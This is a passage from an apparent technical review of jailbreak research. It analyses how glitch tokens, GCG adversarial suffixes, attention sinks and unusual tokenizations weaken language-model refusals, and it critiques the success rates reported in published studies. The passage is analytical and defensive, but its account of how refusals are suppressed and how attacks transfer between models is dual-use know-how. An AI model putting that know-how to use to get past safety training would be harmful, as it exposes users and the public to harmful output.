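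Vector length may also be a poor way to find these tokens. The developers tested two small Qwen2.5 models by asking them to repeat tokens, and flagged a token if the output was close to random under all three prompt formats. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they flagged 0.3% of the 2,000 tokens with the shortest vectors and 0.3% of 2,000 random tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they flagged 0.3% of the short-vector tokens and 0.6% of the random ones. These samples don't support the developers' claim that anomalies are more common among tokens with short vectors.

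### Rare tokens and the wrong baseline

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, covered the widest range of models. They ran GCG on 17 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Pythia families, and on a small model of their own, to find garbled prompts that have the same effect as ordinary ones. To measure a token's influence, they deleted it and recorded how much the model's output distribution changed. The most influential token was usually a punctuation mark or a noun, but this was also true of the ordinary prompts.

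Melamed and colleagues could look up how often each token occurred in the training data for Pythia-1.4B and their own model. The garbled prompts used rarer tokens than the ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give the optimiser a stronger signal.

However, ordinary text is the wrong baseline for judging whether the garbled prompts favour rare tokens. It mostly uses common tokens, while most of the vocabulary is rare, so even a prompt of randomly chosen tokens would contain more rare tokens than ordinary text does. A better comparison is the normalised entropy of the tokens in each collection of prompts, which is 1 when all the tokens are equally frequent. For Pythia, it was 0.80 for the ordinary prompts and 0.93 for the garbled ones. The garbled prompts may just be closer to a random draw from the vocabulary, with no special preference for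 rare tokens.

The proposed mechanism also fits poorly with GCG's ranking rule, because a stronger gradient multiplies the scores of all candidates at a position equally. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out that this rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged. If anything, the rule should favour common tokens in Pythia, since they tend to have longer embedding rows.

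### The enrichment ratio

A fair count compares a group's share of the attack tokens with its share of the tokens that the attack could have used:

$$E = \frac{\text{group's share of tokens in successful attacks}}{\text{group's share of the allowed vocabulary}}.$$

Uniform random choice would give a ratio of 1. In an invented example, GCG can choose from 30,000 tokens and produces 200 successful and 300 failed suffixes, each 20 tokens long.

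| Invented data | Tokens | Under-trained | Enrichment | Rare but well trained | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed vocabulary | 30,000 | 150 (0.5%) | 1 | 3,000 (10%) | 1 |
| Successful suffixes | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) | 3 | 1,200 (30%) | 3 |
| Failed suffixes | 6,000 | 90 (1.5%) | 3 | 1,800 (30%) | 3 |

Under-trained tokens are just as common in failed suffixes as in successful ones, so they have no link with success. Rare but well-trained tokens are enriched by the same factor as under-trained ones, so the optimiser favours rare tokens in general, whether or not they are well trained. Without these two controls, a researcher could easily mistake the first ratio of 3 for evidence that under-trained tokens help attacks.

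The counts also need to control for the starting tokens. Cherepanova and Zou's runs start from a row of exclamation marks, and any that GCG never replaces inflate the punctuation count. If half the positions never change, the measured ratio for every group without exclamation marks is half the ratio among the tokens GCG selected. Starting each run from random allowed tokens and counting only the positions that changed avoids this.

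Data already exist for part of this. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, tested on 741 harmful instructions. Each of the nearly 900,000 results is labelled successful, failed or borderline, but the sample for a token count is still 1,200 because the same suffixes are used with every instruction. Single tokens can be studied without a search. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used reward models, which score answers for use in training, to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the same question. Because the resulting ranking includes every token, the base rate is known exactly.

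The ratio also depends on how glitch tokens are identified. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, vauban's developers flagged 0.6% of a random sample, while *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) flags about 3.9% of the vocabulary using a score based on the model's weights. In Gemma-2-2B, the tokens with the lowest scores are mostly control characters and single ASCII characters, so a count based on this score could include ordinary brackets and find glitch tokens in almost every attack.

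### Tokens that contribute nothing

Even a properly enriched token may contribute nothing to the attack, because GCG has to fill a fixed number of positions even if fewer tokens would work. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took 208 ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B write a particular harmless sentence, and deleted tokens one at a time as long as the output stayed exactly the same. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and non-ASCII characters made up 47% of the deleted tokens and 24% of those that remained.

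So the odd-looking tokens that stand out in a count are the most likely to be padding. Many of the remaining tokens were replaceable too. When Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position, half of the original tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the output unchanged, but the average was 303 because almost any token worked in some positions. *Mask-GCG* (2025) reports similar redundancy in jailbreak suffixes, including one that still worked after being cut from 30 tokens to 18. Counting only the tokens left after pruning would therefore be more informative.

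### How GCG could select a glitch token

The LLaMA-2 result is still hard to explain with the theory. In Geiping and colleagues' default setting, GCG draws candidates only from the 256 tokens with the highest gradient scores at each position, about 1% of the allowed set. A token with a near-zero row should almost never be among them. The exception for tables with a large shared component doesn't apply, because LLaMA-2's average row is close to zero.

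The simplest explanation is that these tokens' embedding rows are not short. Even very rare tokens can have rows of fairly normal length, as they do in Qwen3.8-27B. A string that appears only in web boilerplate could have a row long enough for GCG to propose the string, and the string could still make the model behave strangely.

The token must then do well when GCG tests it on the model. If glitch tokens only produced noise, as vauban's developers expect, they should usually lose to other candidates, because noise makes the target text less likely. Repeated selection suggests a useful effect, perhaps that the token disrupts the model's tendency to answer as an assistant. But a useless token can also pass this test and stay in the prompt, because in the version of GCG that Cherepanova and Zou print, the best candidate in each batch replaces the current prompt even if it is slightly worse.

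LLaMA-2's weights are public, so anyone can check the lengths of the five rows. If the lengths are ordinary, the conflict with the theory disappears, but an audit for short vectors would miss the glitch tokens that attacks are known to select.

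## Tests that put glitch tokens into harmful requests

One way to test whether a glitch token helps an attack is to add it to a request that a model should refuse and check whether the model still refuses. This is more direct than counting the tokens in successful suffixes, which can't show whether a glitch token contributed to the success. Three published tests of this kind all report that refusals failed, but their figures differ widely. The average unsafe rate was 96% in one and 23% in another. In the third, 20 of 22 tokens removed the refusal, but the model produced gibberish instead of an answer.

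### Two studies by one team

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens get past the safety training of many models through "straightforward exploitation methods". The average unsafe rate across the models they evaluated was 96.36%, and it fell to 2.87% after they edited the tokens' rows in the embedding table with a method called GlitchEdit. They disclosed the findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

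Five of the same researchers worked on a second test, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), whose team says it followed the earlier protocol. For each of three models, the team wrote 1,000 harmful requests, each containing one glitch token drawn at random from that model's list. The model produced up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged the outputs and agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100. It rated 30.9% of Mistral-7B's outputs unsafe, 22.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's and 17.3% of Llama-3.1-70B's, an average of 23.4%.

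A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, a definition that goes back to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. About 19.5% of Mistral-7B's vocabulary meets this definition, as does about 12% of the other two models' vocabularies. Between 15% and 29% of the listed tokens fail only the counting task. The vauban toolkit's stricter scan of two small Qwen2.5 models flagged less than 1% of tokens. So the 23.4% figure covers tokens that a model handles imperfectly, and many of them may have ordinary rows in the embedding table.

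*GlitchPatch* also cites the 2024 study as earlier evidence that glitch tokens cause unsafe output, but that study provides almost no evidence that they weaken refusals. In its tests, models had to repeat, spell and count strings, and the prompts were worded to avoid triggering refusals. The most common symptoms were spelling mistakes and random characters, which are good evidence that glitch tokens confuse models.

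### Missing refusals and harmful answers

A model can stop refusing harmful requests without giving useful answers. vauban's developers saw an extreme case when they put each of 22 confirmed anomalous tokens in front of harmful requests. Twenty of the tokens removed the refusal, but the models wrote a jumble of words in many languages. The entropy of their predictions, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was between 9.0 and 9.8, compared with about 1.9 normally. The developers conclude that the models couldn't refuse the requests because they could no longer parse them.

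The developers' selection method partly guaranteed this result, because their scan flagged only tokens that made the output close to random. It would have missed a token that caused a coherent mistake, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" did in ChatGPT. The developers also don't say how many requests they used, how they judged the outputs, or how often ordinary tokens in the same position removed the refusal. Still, the test shows that at least in very small models, a glitch token can remove a refusal without giving the attacker anything useful.

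Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe the scoring rule of StrongREJECT, a published set of instructions for judging models. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

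$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7. Gibberish isn't a refusal, but it should get the lowest rating on both scales and therefore the same score as a refusal, 0. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases would count all the gibberish as a success. The success rate for the same vauban outputs could therefore be 91% of tokens or about 0%, depending on the judge.

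Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the judge matters for attacks that were not designed around glitch tokens. They used 50 harmful requests on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the three models except in the last row.

| Test | No refusal phrase found | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one answer | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
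| GCG suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Request framed as science fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Request translated into four less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Plain request, 100 answers (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack is the clearest case. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. The judges differ in more than strictness, since the science fiction attack scored zero with the classifier and more than a third under the StrongREJECT criteria.

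Even when the output is coherent, a reply that doesn't begin with a refusal is often not harmful. Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, changed characters in harmful requests so that the tokenizer split the words most relevant to safety. Across five models, this removed the refusal at the start of the reply for 80% to 100% of the requests that the model had previously refused. Of those replies, 48% were harmful, with a range of 29% to 65% between models. Automated judges also mistake other kinds of replies for harmful compliance. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, hand-labelled 56 responses that a widely used safety classifier had marked unsafe. Of these, 39 were harmful compliance, 9 were off topic, 7 were refusals and 1 was broken text.

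The unsafe outputs in *GlitchPatch* are probably not the kind of gibberish that vauban's developers saw. In a separate experiment on the same three models, the team put 500 glitch tokens per model into ordinary sentences and asked questions about the other words. The models answered between 87% and 92% correctly, and repairing the token by re-encoding it changed this by at most 0.2 percentage points, so most of these tokens leave the rest of a prompt readable. But an output of 64 tokens is only about fifty English words. It can show that a model has begun to comply, but it seldom contains much help. The judge also makes errors, and if the 7% of disagreements all went the same way, the average rate would be about 16% or 30% instead of 23.4%.

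### The gap between 96% and 23%

*GlitchPatch* presents its 23.4% as a reproduction of the earlier finding but does not discuss why the earlier figure was four times as high. The gap remains unexplained, though simple arithmetic rules out some obvious causes.

The choice of models alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If Mistral-7B had also scored 30.9% in the earlier study, that study would have needed at least 18 other models, all scoring 100%, to average 96.36%.

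The number of attempts per request could greatly affect the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With the three rates from *GlitchPatch*, trying 14 different tokens on each request and counting any success would give an average of about 96%. Using the most effective tokens instead of random ones would also raise the rate, as would counting every response without a refusal as a success.

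However, more attempts or a more lenient judge should also raise the rate after repair. GlitchEdit left 2.87% of outputs unsafe in the earlier study and 8.8% in the later one, even though the later study started from a much lower rate. The difference may come from how many tokens were repaired. In *GlitchPatch*, GlitchEdit fixed only 53% to 65% of the glitch tokens in these three models, and the rest went into the requests unchanged. If the earlier study tested a small set of potent tokens and successfully edited nearly all of them, that would explain both its high starting rate and its low rate after repair. This is a guess about the study's design and would need checking against the individual outputs.

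The lower figure is the better estimate of the effect of a random token from one of these long lists, because the sampling, the output length and the judge's agreement with people are all known. It would be a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve by searching for the best token.

### The request without the token

Both studies mainly compare a glitch token before repair with the same kind of token after repair. *GlitchPatch* doesn't report a run of the same requests without the added token, or with an ordinary rare token in its place. Without a run that leaves out the token, we can't tell how much of the 23.4% the models would have produced anyway.

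That baseline can be high. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, Nguyen and colleagues found that Vicuna successfully answered 24% of plain requests on the first try, while Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B answered none. Mistral-7B is a particular worry because it answered 21 of 100 harmful requests before Lin and colleagues attacked it. They used a looser judge and different requests, but the figure is close to the 30.9% that *GlitchPatch* reports with glitch tokens.

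An ordinary rare token is an equally important control, because refusals also fail under changes unrelated to glitch tokens. Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each of 200 harmful requests, and the unsafe rate of OLMo-2-7B rose from 0% to 19.5%. Lin and colleagues weakened Mistral-7B's refusals by appending a single space, and they note that many of the tokens they found effective are very common in training data. A strange string in the middle of a request may have much the same effect as a few typing errors.

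### Repairs as a causal test

The repair results provide part of the missing control. The GlitchPatch method replaces a glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string. This changes how that string is encoded but leaves the request's text and the model's weights the same. The team compared GlitchPatch with three repairs that work inside the model.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed (average) | Unsafe: Mistral-7B | Unsafe: Qwen3.8-27B | Unsafe: Llama-3.1-70B | Unsafe: average |
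|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.9% | 22.1% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber (corrects activations) | 26% | 28.3% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| GlitchCleaner (adds a small trained module) | 73% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| GlitchEdit (edits the embedding row) | 60% | 12.7% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| GlitchPatch (re-encodes the string) | 87% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

Re-encoding removed about three quarters of the unsafe outputs, a drop far too large to be chance with 1,000 requests per model. So about 17 of the 23.4 percentage points depend on how a single string is encoded, and the harmful wording of the requests can't explain them.

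The result also eases the worry about Mistral-7B. Its unsafe rate with the re-encoded string was 9.2%, so its rate for the plain requests under this judge is probably no higher, unless adding a readable string makes the model more cautious. Some of the remaining unsafe outputs must come from tokens GlitchPatch failed to fix. If those tokens still produced unsafe outputs at the original rate, the rate for the fixed tokens would be only about 4% on Mistral-7B and between 2% and 3% on the other two models.

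The test still doesn't show that bad training of the token weakens the refusal, because nobody re-encoded ordinary rare tokens in the same way. Splitting a rare but well-trained word into familiar pieces might restore refusals too, in which case the problem would be rare words in general. The replacement also differs from the original in length, by up to eight tokens, and its pieces may have meanings that make the string easier to recognise. In addition, the team searched many possible splits for one that the model could repeat, spell and count correctly.

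The way a request is split into tokens can heavily affect whether a model refuses it, even when the request contains only familiar words and no chosen glitch token. Wolf and colleagues ran an attack called AdvTok, which leaves the text of a harmful request unchanged and searches for an unusual way to split it into tokens. The attack made OLMo-2-7B give unsafe answers to 40% of 200 requests. The GlitchPatch result is probably more impressive in light of this, because unusual splits tend to weaken refusals and the one in GlitchPatch strengthened them.

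Comparing GlitchCleaner with GlitchEdit tells us more about the embedding table. GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens (73% compared with 60%) but removed only a third of the unsafe outputs, while GlitchEdit removed 62%. On each model, the share of unsafe outputs that GlitchEdit removed was close to the share of tokens it fixed, as expected if fixing a token stopped it from causing any unsafe outputs. Many of the tokens that GlitchCleaner fixed must have kept causing them, so a model's ability to repeat, spell and count a token is evidently not enough to restore the refusal.

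GlitchEdit blends a token's row with the rows of up to ten ordinary neighbours. Because this moves the row directly, it is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a row's position matters. Its success fits the idea that refusals are more likely to fail when a row is out of place, but blending also gives the token some of its neighbours' meaning, so position and content change together. A cleaner test would move each glitch token's row the same distance in a random direction, and would also blend the rows of ordinary rare tokens. If refusals returned only when glitch tokens were blended, that would still not show that position alone explains the effect, but it would make a general effect of disturbing the row much less likely.

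### Transfer between models

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also reports that glitch tokens transfer, causing unsafe behaviour across model families and tokenizers, in commercial models, and in moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content. This would let an attacker find a glitch token in an open model and use its string against a closed one.

It is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on the embedding table, though. A user can only send the string, and a model with a different tokenizer will often split it into several ordinary tokens, so that model never looks up the row that caused trouble in the first one. GlitchPatch deliberately does much the same thing, and most of the unsafe outputs disappear.

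Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Developers build tokenizers from similar web text, so the same leftover string may be a single, badly trained token in several vocabularies. Another tokenizer might also split the string badly. On three models, *GlitchPatch* fixed only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens when it replaced each one with the two pieces the tokenizer had merged to make it, compared with 85% to 89% when it searched for the best split. Or the string may be strange enough as text to weaken refusals however the model encodes it, as random character changes did in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. In that case, the embedding table would have little to do with the transfer.

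vauban's scans give some reason to expect poor transfer between rows. The two Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer, but different kinds of token were anomalous in each. In the smaller model they were mostly truncated words from various languages, and in the larger one mostly pieces of Arabic and Cyrillic text. With only 22 confirmed tokens, this is weak evidence, and it concerns tokens that make a model collapse, which may transfer differently from tokens that merely weaken a refusal.

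Researchers could find out by checking how each target model tokenizes the transferred strings, then reporting separate unsafe rates for those that remain one token and those that split. If both groups work equally well, the original glitch token's embedding row can't explain why the attack transfers between models.

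## Studies of what suffix tokens and glitch tokens do inside the model

GlitchEdit's results suggest that a token's row in the embedding table affects whether a model refuses. Most research on what happens inside a model during an attack supports a different view, that a suffix succeeds or fails in the middle and later layers, where it changes which parts of the prompt the model draws on just before it answers. Many different tokens could do this, whatever their rows look like. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, because the network computes every later state from rows of the table. But if the second view is right, a row's length or hub count is a poor guide to how useful the token is in an attack.

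### The path from the suffix to the answer

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a Transformer. At position $i$, an attention head compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ from each position up to and including $i$, and uses the results to average the value vectors $v_j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d'}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d'}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

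where $d'$ is the length of the query and key lists. The weights sum to 1, so attention that goes to a suffix can't also go to the harmful request in front of it.

After the user's text, a chat template adds a few tokens that open the model's reply, and the model computes the first word of its answer from its state at the last of them. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how GCG suffixes reach that state, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens and copied internal states from one run into another. Both interventions pointed to a short path from the suffix to the final template tokens that the attack depends on.

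They then measured how much of the information arriving at the template tokens comes from the suffix. GCG suffixes supplied an unusually large share compared with six kinds of control suffix. In the later-middle layers, but not the first ones, suffixes that worked on more requests also supplied a larger share. Weakening this mechanism at least halved attack success and did little damage to the model's other abilities.

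This is good evidence for the rival account, because the success rate changed when the researchers changed the attention. It doesn't explain why some tokens dominate more than others, and the embedding table could still be part of the reason.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found a related pattern in four models, where attention to the harmful request fell as an attack progressed and its success rate rose. This happened with token-swapping attacks like GCG and with attacks that reword the prompt or add example conversations, which don't need strange tokens. Adding examples makes a prompt longer, and that alone may draw some attention away from the request. But length doesn't explain the drop under token-swapping attacks, because they keep the suffix at a fixed length.

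### Attention sinks in suffixes

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention although it carries little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant, and that putting the weight on a token with a small value vector has little effect on the head's output.

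*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. In tests on several models and suffix attacks, amplifying the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%.

These are the largest relative changes found. A rise of 276% multiplies a success rate by 3.76, so the original rate in that case was at most about 27%. A cut of 84% leaves roughly one in six of the original successes. The effect is clearly large, but measuring how much of it is specific to sinks requires a comparison with amplifying or weakening non-sink suffix tokens by the same amount.

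The usual attention sinks are the marker that starts a text, punctuation and chat markers, all of which are very common in training data. This fits the token counts, in which punctuation and pieces of chat markers recurred. If GCG selects tokens partly because they form sinks, it would tend to favor some of the best-trained tokens in the vocabulary.

### The refusal direction

The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's internal states on requests it should refuse and its states on harmless ones. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a vector $r$. Researchers remove the direction from a state $x$ by computing $x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$, or add it by adding a multiple of $r$. *Minionese* (2026) credits Arditi and colleagues (2024) with showing that removing the direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests and that adding it makes models refuse harmless ones.

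The direction strongly affects refusal but doesn't fully control it. In a replication reported in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *Minionese* also describes later work that found families of directions that can control refusal, and a separate direction that represents whether the model recognises a request as harmful. A jailbreak can apparently suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

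The ICML paper connects suffix sinks to this direction. Each sink slightly changes the states of later tokens along it, and these changes add up over many layers to suppress the refusal signal. This would explain how a token with little content of its own can affect an answer so much.

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) built suffixes for Llama-2-7b-chat specifically to reduce the refusal direction. They compared these with a standard GCG suffix and with removing the direction from the model's states. The table gives each method's success rate on harmful requests, according to three judges.

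| Method | No refusal phrase found | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard GCG suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at the direction in one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at the direction in all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the model's states | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Judged only by a search for refusal phrases, the suffix aimed at all layers was almost as effective as removing the direction, but the HarmBench judge found almost no harmful answers. The suffixes may have reduced the direction too little, or disturbed the answers in other ways. Cakar and colleagues think the broadest target succeeded because refusal is spread across the network, though they allow that a broader target may simply give the optimiser more to work with. The ranking of the targets is uncertain, because the narrower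 target did slightly better under HarmBench and each figure comes from one suffix.

These suffixes also can't be used to show that ordinary suffixes work through the refusal direction, because the researchers designed them to affect that direction. The ICML result is better evidence on that point.

### How a token becomes a sink

If sinks matter to attacks, the embedding table could still contribute by determining which tokens form them. The most detailed evidence comes from LLaMA-2.

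Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that the first attention layer marks the first token of a text, which it can recognise because that token has nothing before it and can only attend to itself. One or two neurons in the next layer then respond to the mark and make the token's state extremely large, which attracts attention in later layers. Switching those neurons off greatly reduced the state's size.

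A long run of one repeated token can trigger the mechanism by mistake. The repeated tokens' value vectors in the first layer are practically identical, so their weighted average is the same vector whatever the weights. The repeated tokens therefore resemble a first token and become sinks too. This took between 450 and 4,000 repetitions in the four models tested, and it made models start producing unrelated text. It didn't work for every token in LLaMA-2. In the same model, Yona and colleagues also got very large states from pairs of different tokens that rely on the same attention head. Those tokens are ordinary words and word fragments, so a token's identity matters here even when the token isn't badly trained.

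Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing the embedding table itself. They removed the attention layers from LLaMA2-7B and ran each token in the vocabulary through the model on its own. Without attention, a token's state depends only on its row in the table and the network's fixed weights. Four of the five tokens with the largest states were the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the line break and the marker that starts a text. In the intact model, the state of the first full stop in a text becomes large whatever comes before it.

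Wang and colleagues also found that the growth happens in the second layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, and is triggered when the incoming state has a large component along one particular direction. Tokens at the start of a text have that component, and the average length of their states jumps from 3.5 to 932. When the same tokens come second, their states mostly lack it and stay small.

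So the embedding table does influence attention sinks in LLaMA-2, because the embedding of a token such as the full stop contains the trigger. But the effect depends on the embedding's direction, and the known examples are common punctuation. The run over the whole vocabulary must have included the glitch tokens that Geiping and colleagues found in LLaMA-2 attacks, so checking whether those tokens have unusually large hidden states would take little extra work.

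Other models form sinks in other ways. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that behave normally up to layer 22 and then turn into sinks, so a check of the first few layers would miss them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that GPT-2's sinks depend partly on how it encodes position, but that models lacking just one of the components involved, whichever it is, still have sinks.

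### Abnormal activations from glitch tokens

Research on glitch tokens has developed separately from research on suffixes. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then compared the model's internal values when prompted with the failed tokens and with an equal number of randomly chosen normal tokens.

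Normal tokens produced fairly smooth distributions of attention weights and tightly grouped MLP activations, while the distributions for glitch tokens were irregular and scattered. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31 of 32. Two other models also showed differences between normal and glitch tokens, though in another form. In Qwen-7B-Chat, attention weights mostly fell between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but clustered between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

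The distributions show how large the attention weights are but not which tokens receive them, so they aren't yet evidence that glitch tokens form sinks. A weight above 0.8 means that one token receives more than 80% of a head's attention, as a sink would, but that token could be the glitch token, one at the start of the text or something else.

The comparison also has a weak control, because the random normal tokens match the glitch tokens in number but probably not in frequency, spelling or language. The researchers defined glitch tokens by failure on the repetition task and measured activations on that same task, so some of the late differences may reflect a model about to give a wrong answer. An ordinary token that the model fails to repeat for another reason might show similar differences.

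The problem probably begins before the late layers, where it becomes most visible. In the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested for *GlitchPatch*, re-encoding glitch tokens as ordinary ones fixed an average of 85.1% of them, so the later layers work well enough for most of these tokens when they get a better input. That supports the embedding account for glitch tokens, although the GlitchCleaner results showed that a token can pass the repetition, spelling and counting tests and still weaken refusals.

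### What normalisation does to a short row

One possible link between the two accounts starts from the way many models treat vector length. Before each layer reads a vector, the model applies root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm). Leaving out some learned weights, it computes

$$\text{RMSNorm}(e) = \frac{e}{\sqrt{\|e\|^2/d + \varepsilon}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without $\varepsilon$, the length cancels completely, as *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) points out in a study of image generators. A row and the same row shrunk a hundredfold would look identical to the first layer.

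The hypothesis is that normalisation makes some badly trained tokens more disruptive than their short embedding rows suggest. In an untied embedding table, weight decay shrinks an untrained token's row but leaves its random starting direction unchanged. Normalisation would then scale the row back up, so the first layer would receive a meaningless direction at the same strength as a well-learned one.

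Whether this happens depends on how short the row is. The output has length $\sqrt{d}\,\|e\|/\sqrt{\|e\|^2 + \varepsilon d}$, so rows much shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ stay short. The next table gives the output length for rows of 5,120 numbers, as in Qwen3.8-27B, with the two values of $\varepsilon$ that Liu and colleagues describe as usual. The first two row lengths are the Qwen model's medians for ordinary tokens and for padding rows, and the last is typical of OLMoE's unused rows.

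| Length of the row | Length after normalisation, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | Length after normalisation, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 71.3 | 69.5 |
| 0.23 | 68.3 | 51.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3.4 trillionths | 3.4 billionths | 1.1 billionths |

With the smaller constant, a row a quarter of the usual length reaches the first layer at 96% of the usual strength. A near-zero row still arrives with almost no strength, so the hypothesis applies to moderately short rows but fails for the shortest ones, which are the easiest for an audit to find.

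Length also matters outside the normalised branch. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) notes that the raw vector still enters the running sum to which each layer adds its output. In an invented example, if the first attention layer added a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to the token's row, a row of length 0.93 would turn by 28 degrees and one of length 0.23 by 65. Context would overwrite the shorter row much faster. This might limit the damage from a meaningless direction, or it might make it easier for neighbouring tokens to turn the token into something else.

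None of these studies tests whether a short, badly learned embedding row weakens refusals in this way, so the link remains a hypothesis. The hypothesis also can't explain attacks that use punctuation tokens with well-trained embeddings.

### Testing whether geometry predicts sinks and refusals

An experiment could join the two accounts by putting one token at a time into a fixed place in the same set of requests. For each token $t$, it would record how much attention later tokens give it and how far it shifts the refusal direction at the last template token. Each of these could serve as the outcome $\Delta_t$ in

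$$\Delta_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log \|e_t\| + \beta_2 \log(1 + N_k(t)) + \beta_3 \log(1 + f_t) + \text{error},$$

where $N_k(t)$ is the token's hub count and $f_t$ is how often it occurs in the training data. If geometry matters beyond rarity, $\beta_1$ or $\beta_2$ should clearly differ from zero. The rival account predicts that both will be close to zero once frequency is in the equation. A judge would also need to read the answers, because a shift in the refusal direction can accompany nonsense as well as compliance.

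There is little reason to expect hub count to affect the network directly, because the network never compares rows of the input embedding table by distance. Being near many other tokens can affect its behaviour only through a correlated property, such as a small norm or an unusual direction.

Token frequency is harder to measure. LLaMA-2 has the best-studied sinks and a published list of glitch tokens, but its training data aren't public. OLMoE is a better candidate because it has an open corpus, an untied embedding table and a version trained to follow instructions. OLMo 2, from the same family, would be less useful because its developers exempted the embeddings from weight decay, which kept unused rows from shrinking.

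Even in OLMoE, the tokens that never occur in training almost all have embeddings of the same length, so the equation can't separate the effect of length from the effect of missing training. The experimenter has to change those embedding rows directly. Lengthening a moderately short row without changing its direction should make little difference if normalisation already compensates for its length. Turning the row towards a well-trained token without changing its length should then do more to restore refusals.

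Liu and colleagues have already done the rescaling for another purpose. They shrank one vector in the middle of a text from length 1 to less than $10^{-30}$, and in Llama-3.1-8B the largest gradient at that position stayed between 56 and 98. This suggests that length alone has no dramatic effect in a standard Transformer, but they measured gradients, not refusals. The test would also need to cover several architectures, because sinks form through different circuits in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2.

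## How accurately audits of the embedding table find faulty tokens

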